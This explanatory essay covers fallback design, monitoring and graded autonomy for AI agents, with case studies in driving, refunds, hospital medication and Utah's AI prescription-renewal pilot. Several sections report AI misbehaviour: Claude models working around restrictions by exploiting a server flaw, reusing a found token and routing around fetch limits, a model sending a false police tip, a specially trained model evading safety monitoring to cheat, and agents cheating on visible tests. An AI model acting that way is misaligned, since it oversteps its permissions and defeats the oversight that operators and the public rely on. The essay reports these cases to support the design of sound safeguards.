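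The safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the job, so it can be simple enough for engineers to verify, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. For an agent that works on a database, the equivalent might be a program that only cancels the unfinished transaction and closes the agent's connections.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Consider a delivery robot whose safe controller only brakes. At speed *v*, with a braking deceleration of *b*, the robot needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 2 m/s and 2 m/s², that is 1 metre. But the monitor checks only every *T* seconds, and the complex controller might accelerate at its maximum rate, *a*, between checks. The monitor must therefore switch if the nearest obstacle is closer than

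*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms give the distance the robot could cover before the next check. The last term gives its stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then. If *a* is 1 m/s² and the monitor checks every half second, the robot has to start braking 2.7 metres from an obstacle. With a check every tenth of a second, it can wait until it is 1.3 metres away. A slow monitor can still be safe, but it makes the robot brake for many obstacles that the complex controller would have avoided.

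A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring a system back to a stable condition. When engineers can prove only a small region, the complex controller gets less freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges that freedom for mobile robots by calculating the region during operation to suit the current context. The robots can also switch between several safe controllers. The system stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults. Like a modem, it sets its limits according to current conditions, using a method that engineers fixed beforehand.

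Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and *GURU* lists uses in flight control and spacecraft. The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the supervised controller is the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. A warning alone would not help a pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

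The method also works for a controller whose internals nobody can inspect. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, which relies on checks during operation instead. Most companies that use a commercial AI model cannot inspect its internals either.

AI deployments lack a reliable way to tell how close an agent is to an unrecoverable state. Engineers can calculate where a robot will stop, but they have no equation for whether a company can recover from a misleading email to its customers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts the Simplex idea to agents that change cloud infrastructure by placing a gate before each change. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sound remains probabilistic.

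### Stopping safely in automated driving

In automated driving, the lower state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A failed sensor might trigger it, or snow if the car was designed for dry roads. At level 4 and above, the system has to reach this state by itself.

The best stopping place depends on what still works. A car that has lost one camera may be able to reach the next exit, while a car that has lost all of them may have to stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes acting earlier, when the estimated safety margin falls below a threshold, so that the vehicle could slow down or leave more space while it still had those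 options. The proposal has not yet been validated. Its margin estimate comes from machine learning, so it might be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions that make a fallback necessary.

The manoeuvre can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision.

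Pulling over is normally safer than standing in traffic, but the software had misunderstood what had happened. An AI agent that tries to repair its own mistake can also misunderstand the problem and make it worse, for example by restoring an old backup over a day's valid orders. After an unexplained failure, a fallback should change as little as possible until someone has found the cause.

### Fewer permissions or a different model

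An operator's software can remove an agent's permissions within seconds, but credentials it has already issued may remain valid. An agent that acts every 5 seconds could use a one-hour access token up to 720 more times. A script the agent started on another machine may also keep running. The operator therefore has to revoke tokens and stop running jobs as well as change the agent's settings.

Removing write access also stops the agent from undoing its own work. In the database example, the agent would leave the records split between two places. A separate recovery program, which the operator has already tested, should have permission to finish or reverse the move.

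Switching to another model keeps the service running. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Claude Fable 5 openly redirected restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. Under another restriction, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fable 5 weakened its answers without telling the user. Anthropic apologized, calling its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Requests flagged under that restriction would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

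Operators need that visibility to measure reliability. If the second model answers some requests without the operators knowing, they will attribute its errors to the first model, and a sequential test might lower the first model's autonomy because of errors it didn't make.

Anthropic's redirection depends on what a request is about, whereas a fallback for reliability would depend on errors. The fallback model also has to be more predictable at the task, and a less powerful model isn't necessarily more predictable. An older model with a long record in the same company may be a good choice. The fallback model should start with a new conversation where possible, since cheating carried over within a conversation in Vaid's experiments.

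### Handing control to a person

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for drivers without another task and 6.1 seconds for those with one. A fallback has to allow for the slowest drivers as well as the typical ones, and in 26 seconds the car would travel about 800 metres.

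Drivers who have taken back the wheel also may not drive well at first. Gold and colleagues reported in *"Take over!"* (2013) that drivers who had 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those who had 7, but generally less well. Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after they resumed control. These results all come from simulators, where drivers expect something to happen and know they can't get hurt.

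Regulators therefore don't rely on the driver alone. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself.

Comparable takeover times for AI agents are hard to find, but there is evidence that people often miss or dismiss problems. Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through. The company has also reported that its automated monitors correctly flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, but some of its reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

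Carlucci and colleagues suggest another reason review may fail. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of whether the code is right. They expect this to affect careful reviewers too, but they inferred this effect from how the work is organised and did not measure it.

Office software has one advantage over a car, which is that the operator can often freeze it while a person works out what has happened. That person needs a record of what the agent has done, which steps are unfinished and where the last safe stopping point was. An operator can measure its own takeover times by freezing an agent at random moments in a test environment, asking an employee to finish the task and checking the result.

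### When an agent works around a restriction

A fallback can fail if the agent doesn't stop when it is blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives examples. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

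Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that most of these behaviours were forms of what Anthropic called persistence, in which a model that could not complete a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping. During one statistics project, a model used a token it had found in a state agency's public dashboard to avoid the fee for searching the agency's database.

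It is unclear how often this happens. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases are still strong evidence against assuming that an agent will stop when it meets a restriction.

Users usually want an agent to keep trying when a command fails, because one that gave up every time would finish very little. But its response has to depend on the kind of failure. After a timeout it can try again, and if a file is missing it can look elsewhere. If a system denies permission, requires payment or blocks an action, the agent should stop pursuing that goal, even by other routes, and report the refusal to someone who can decide. The signal was unambiguous for modems, because a requested rate of zero could only mean that the call was over.

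The software that runs the agent's tools should apply this rule, since the agent may misclassify a refusal as a fault. After a refusal, the software can suspend the task and wait for a person. Some cases will be unclear because websites sometimes return the same error for a broken page and a forbidden one. The software could reasonably treat an unclear error as a refusal if the agent's next step would use a new credential or a different route to the same data.

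The operator's instructions also affect whether an agent stops. Anthropic advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the agent has no clear prohibition. Anthropic also advises them to confirm that a task is possible before assigning it, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. The same problem arises when an office manager asks for a report based on data the agent may not open.

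The false police tip had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The model did not encounter a refusal, so a rule about refusals would not have stopped it. The operator needed an outer limit on submitting anything to a real website.

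Anthropic also took far too long to detect the problems. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police in October, but they had already marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. In a separate case, Anthropic didn't discover a January 2026 break-in until at least August. A fast way to stop the agent would have made no difference in either case, because nobody knew about the problem.

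Anthropic responded to the October findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Like a modem's fallback, this is a return to a more restricted state. The suspension makes some tests less realistic and rules out others. When Anthropic tried its new tools, they blocked every case in the report, but they may do less well on workarounds nobody has seen yet.

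### Keeping the fallback outside the agent

Unlike an instruction to stop, cutting off internet access works even if the model doesn't cooperate. Anthropic reports that the models sometimes tried to stop the task in the earlier cybersecurity incidents. That is encouraging, but an operator can't base a fallback on behavior that happens only some of the time.

Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations. The model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, so the experiment suggests what could happen in the worst case rather than in ordinary use. A fallback still has to work in that case, and an agent that can switch off its monitor can defeat any fallback that depends on the monitor.

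The program that stops an agent should therefore run under a separate account, with credentials that the agent can't read. The system should also restrict the agent if the monitor fails. For example, the agent's permissions could expire every 60 seconds unless the monitor renews them. If the monitor crashes, an agent that acts every 5 seconds can then take at most 12 more actions.

Separate programs can still share a weakness. *GURU* reports that the main concern about common failures in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy has the same weakness with machine-learned components. If an agent wrongly concludes that a real website is part of a simulation, a monitor built on the same model may accept its reasoning. At least one layer should be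 a simple limit that the agent's reasoning cannot change, such as a blocked network connection or a cap on the number of payments.

If a monitor is too sensitive, staff may start to ignore its alarms or turn it off. Even if it wrongly stops only 1 action in 1,000, an agent that acts every 5 seconds will halt about every 83 minutes. The operator can reduce these false stops by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak warning might hold one action for review, while an attempt to get past a refusal would end the task.

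An operator should also trigger the fallback at random points while the agent performs real tasks on copied data, and time how long the agent takes to stop. In the database example, one such test would have revealed the split records before the agent touched a real customer's address.

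## The procedure worked through for three deployments

An agent that writes code, one that grants refunds and one that enters hospital medication orders could all go through the same procedure, from outer limits to fallback. The results differ mainly because a mistake might cost $20 in the first case and kill a patient in the third.

### When removing review pays

When a person reviews an agent's task, the review takes time but catches failures. If it would catch every failure, removing it pays only if

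failure rate < saving per task ÷ cost of a failure

The table applies this break-even rule to illustrative figures. The last column uses the zero-failure bound to give the number of tasks the AI must complete without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the limit.

| Agent | Saving per task | Cost of a failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean tasks needed |
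|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $5 | $20 | 25% | 11 |
| Refunds | $2 | $100 | 2% | 149 |
| Medication | $2 | $1,000,000 | 2 in a million | About 1.5 million |

An agent that fails at exactly the break-even rate would fail about three times in that many tasks, in any row. Those failures would cost about $55 in coding, $300 in refunds and $3 million in medication. An operator can reduce these costs by choosing outer limits that make each failure cheaper.

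The next table gives one way to run each deployment.

| Step | Coding agent | Refund agent | Medication agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer limit | No access to the main code or live systems | $150 a refund and $3,000 a day | A physician or pharmacist approves every order |
| Probe | 23 past tasks from the same repository | Past requests, plus invented attempts at fraud | Past cases, then shadow operation with planted errors |
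| Error signal | Hidden tests, and changes that engineers undo | Audit of random decisions, including refunds granted | Corrections by pharmacists, and later harm to patients |
| Going up | At most two failures in 23 tasks | 149 clean audited decisions over at least 30 days | Only from suggesting orders to drafting them in full |
| Going down | Sequential test | Sequential test, or any sign of organised fraud | One serious error, or a change of model |
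| Fallback | Discard the branch | Cancel pending payments and pass requests to staff | Staff write the orders themselves |

### A coding agent on a separate branch

The coding figures assume an engineer costs $60 an hour, takes five minutes to review a change and needs 20 minutes to find and undo a bad one. They also assume the agent works on a separate branch, a copy of the code that doesn't affect the product until someone merges it. At the lower autonomy level, an engineer reads each change before it joins the branch. At the higher level, changes join the branch after automatic tests, and the engineer reviews the whole branch before merging it.

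The branch keeps the cost of failures low. If a bad change could reach customers and cost the company $10,000, the break-even rate would fall from 25% to 0.05%, and the team would need nearly 6,000 clean tasks instead of 11.

Running 11 tasks may take less than a day, but an agent that fails 10% of the time has only a 31% chance of completing them all without a failure. A test that allows two failures in 23 tasks gives the same confidence that the failure rate is below the 25% limit. The extra 12 tasks are well worth running because they raise the same agent's chance of passing to 59%.

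Real failure rates can be well above this limit. Maintainers in METR's 2026 study would have rejected about half of the older agents' code that passed automated tests. Merging requires better code than keeping it on a branch does, so a current agent might pass easily. The team should still use hidden tests, because Vaid's agents cheated on a visible one, and should count every change that an engineer later has to undo.

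### An agent that grants refunds

A refund agent can pay someone who isn't entitled to a refund or refuse someone who is, and customers will mostly complain about the second mistake. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, half of each kind. If 60% of wrongly refused customers complain and nobody reports an overpayment, a company that relied on complaints would estimate a failure rate of 0.6% and give the agent too much autonomy. If the company also adjusted the agent to reduce complaints, the agent would probably overpay more people. The company needs to audit a random sample of decisions, including granted refunds.

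Past requests make a good probe because the company already knows which ones turned out to be fraudulent, but it can't learn from them how customers will treat the agent. In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office, in a trial called Project Vend. Staff talked the model into handing out discount codes and used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

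Anthropic did not publish a failure rate that could replace the illustrative 2%, and its staff were partly playing with the model. But the trial shows that the cost of a mistake can vary widely, and that customers look for requests the model will grant. Once one customer gets a refund from a refund agent by telling a false story, others may copy it, so a clean record from before then is weak evidence of how the agent will do in the following weeks. The company should test the agent with persistent, dishonest customers and keep auditing after it raises the limit.

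If the company holds each payment for 24 hours and audits a sample every morning, it can cancel suspicious refunds before the money leaves. This meets the timing condition for frauds that the audit catches.

### An agent that enters hospital medication orders

Hospitals already use AI in ordering drugs, but in the systems described by their suppliers and users, a person still approves the orders. *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the company's agent listens to appointments and drafts orders, including prescriptions, for a physician to approve. HLTH (2026) describes an agent at Advocate Health that summarises patients' records for the pharmacists who verify medication orders.

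The illustrative figures support keeping the review step. A hospital that enters 2,000 orders a day would need about two years to reach 1.5 million, and it would probably replace the model before then. If the agent's true rate of serious failure were 1 in 100,000, those 1.5 million orders would include about 15 serious errors. At the assumed $1 million per error, they would cost $15 million, while removing review would save $3 million. The assumed cost may also be too low, since US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

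The hospital could stop at the first serious error, which would come after about 50 days on average. By then it would have saved $200,000 and caused $1 million of harm. If staff took 30 days to recognise the error, the agent would enter another 60,000 orders in the meantime.

A better algorithm for choosing the agent's autonomy level may stop a bad agent sooner, but no algorithm can show that a good agent's serious error rate is below 2 in a million without about 1.5 million clean outcomes or some other evidence. Minor errors might provide that evidence, as the scatter of received symbols did for the Codex modem. If the hospital knew that the agent made one serious error for every 1,000 minor ones, it would only have to show that the minor error rate was below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 orders without a minor error. But nobody has established such a ratio for AI agents, and it might change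 with each model.

Discovery in use is therefore unsound here unless a person reviews every trial before it takes effect. The reviewer can then correct the errors they catch before those errors injure a patient. The hospital can learn from these corrections and let the agent draft more of each order, but a person must still approve every order.

Benchmark results are far below the 99.9998% reliability that the break-even rule requires. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested 12 agents on 100 tasks drawn from real consultations. The best agents completed 46% of them and reliably solved 28% over repeated attempts. Newer models have appeared since May, and the tasks did not cover medication management for hospital inpatients, but even a much better model could still fall far short of the requirement.

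### Utah's test of prescription renewals

The closest real attempt to remove physicians' review is in Utah, where a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Renewal is safer than entering hospital orders because the patient already takes the drug, and harm from a wrong renewal usually develops slowly enough for someone to intervene, whereas a wrong injection can kill within minutes.

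The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets fixed limits on what the AI may do. It may renew only drugs on a set list, and it may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs. Physician review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check renewals before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check renewals afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

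Published accounts of these phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) describes 250 reviews for each class of drug, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase that checks only 10% of cases. The difference matters because the list has 191 drugs, so 250 patients spread over all of them would be little more than one per drug.

If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases had clean renewals, the upper bound on the failure rate per patient would be 0.24%. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician, so a patient might save $35, far more than the illustrative $2. With that saving, a 0.24% failure rate would be low enough only if an average failure cost less than about $14,600. If an average failure cost $1 million, the company would need about 86,000 clean renewals to show that the rate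 was low enough. The $35 probably overstates the saving, since a physician can check a renewal in less time than a video visit takes.

Many drugs on the list may meet the lower standard. Michelle Mello, a professor at Stanford, considers most of them low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a mistake with either can lead to a stroke or dangerous bleeding. The state should apply the break-even rule to each group of drugs separately.

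The first five months of results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the rest, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it excluded renewals the first physician had approved. Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious.

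A physician's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also relayed Doctronic's own analysis, which rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A person still authorised every renewal at that stage, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and its reviewers together.

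The rule for increasing the AI's autonomy is the weakest part of the plan. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for those measures. Each phase instead ends after a certain number of patients. The agreement is clearer about stopping, since either side can end it at any time. The state has also reduced the AI's autonomy without ending the agreement, by removing one drug from the list.

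Errors could go undetected for a long time in the third phase. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error among them. A 5% sample would take 20 months on average to include one such error. Pharmacists and patients might notice sooner, and Doctronic also plans automatic monitoring, but the sample alone would be a poor trigger for a fallback.

### Rare disasters and failures shared by many copies

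The break-even rule uses the average cost of a failure, which a short test can badly underestimate. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong refunds cost the company $20 each and the other is a fraud that costs $80,000. The average is about $100, but nearly every error in a test will cost $20, so the company might set its limit at a 10% error rate instead of 2%. At that error rate, it would lose about $10 per task to save $2.

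A cap on the agent's payments helps more than a longer test. Under a cap of $3,000 a day, an $80,000 fraud would take at least 27 days, leaving many morning audits in which to catch it. The medication agent has no equivalent cap, because a single order can kill a patient.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. A physician who misunderstands a new dosing rule puts their own patients at risk, but an AI model that misreads the rule can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. If 100 hospitals each enter 2,000 orders a day through copies of one model, and the fault affects one order in 1,000, there will be 200 wrong orders on the first day.

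The hospitals could pool their results and reach 1.5 million orders in seven and a half days, but this would be much weaker evidence than it looks. If the event that triggers the fault happens once every two years, the chance of seeing it in that time is about 1%. Running more copies produces more orders but doesn't make the event more likely to happen in those days. The operator needs tests spread over time and should introduce each new model at a few sites first.

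Shared failures also strain the fallback, because a company that keeps only a small group of physicians for the cases its AI refers won't have enough to handle every case when the AI stops working. But if hospitals report faults to each other, a fault that one hospital finds can be corrected in every copy of the AI within hours, which is much faster than retraining thousands of physicians.

### Who gains from a higher level

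The break-even rule gives a dangerous answer if the operator ignores harm to other people. Suppose a hospital expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm its errors cause. Its cost per failure is then $100,000, and its break-even rate rises from 2 to 20 failures per million orders. At that rate, a million orders would save the hospital $2 million, enough to cover its claims, while patients would bear another $18 million in harm.

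Doctronic has similar reasons to favour less review. Its own physicians judge the AI's decisions, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could help patients who would otherwise go without their drugs. However, the extra approvals would be in cases that the AI previously sent to a physician, and its record on easier cases would be poor evidence of how well it handles these.

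Success can also lead officials to approve different uses. Mello warns of scope creep, in which approval of one AI system soon leads to a much larger role for AI. In October 2026 Utah approved three more healthcare pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state also let Nolla Health's AI write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctronic's results with renewals are little evidence for letting another company's AI write new prescriptions.

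Liability can bring an operator's costs closer to the true costs. Utah's agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Mello points out that courts have not yet settled who is responsible when such a system causes harm. Insurers may also struggle to cover failures that affect many patients at once.

A more direct protection would be to require outside consent for a rise in autonomy, as the Codex modems did for a rise in rate. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the state's agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state has since formed a working group with the board and started an independent evaluation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports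 that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, which makes the state's own checks more important.

### The errors and costs of permanent review

People who want to remove review can fairly reply that human reviewers make errors too. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a simulated test in which 28.3% of medication orders contained an error under current practice, compared with 6.6% when prescribers used a computer tool. Most such errors would cost far less than $1 million, so these rates can't be compared with the limit of 2 in a million, but they do show that orders written by people are a poor standard of safety.

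Reviewers also miss errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists on 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists working with an AI system were the most accurate, but at only 61%. They were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists working alone on errors that could cause serious harm.

Review also takes time and can delay urgent treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information Doctronic's AI has with what people usually have when they decide on renewals. An AI system shouldn't have to meet a standard that ordinary care doesn't. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often harder than they look, because a request may be a chance to notice that the patient is getting worse. A physician who renews a prescription without speaking to the patient can miss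 that chance too.

Once review is imperfect, it is worth its cost only if

share of failures caught > cost of review ÷ (failure rate × cost of a failure)

A medication agent that fails once in 100,000 orders causes an expected $10 of harm per order. Review costs $2 an order, so it is worth keeping if it catches more than 20% of serious errors. Pharmacists may well catch that many, but the testers in Anthropic's approval study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would be too few here.

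If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in a million, even perfect review would prevent only $1 of harm for every $2 spent. A hospital with 2,000 orders a day would waste about $730,000 a year on review. It would have no quick way to discover this, so part of the cost of permanent review comes from not knowing the failure rate.

The hospital can test its reviewers by planting errors in draft orders that never reach a patient. If they catch too few, improving review will usually be safer than removing it. An AI check may help, but it can also make people less careful. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on prescription checking, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as proof that an order is correct. The planted errors should therefore include some that the AI check misses.
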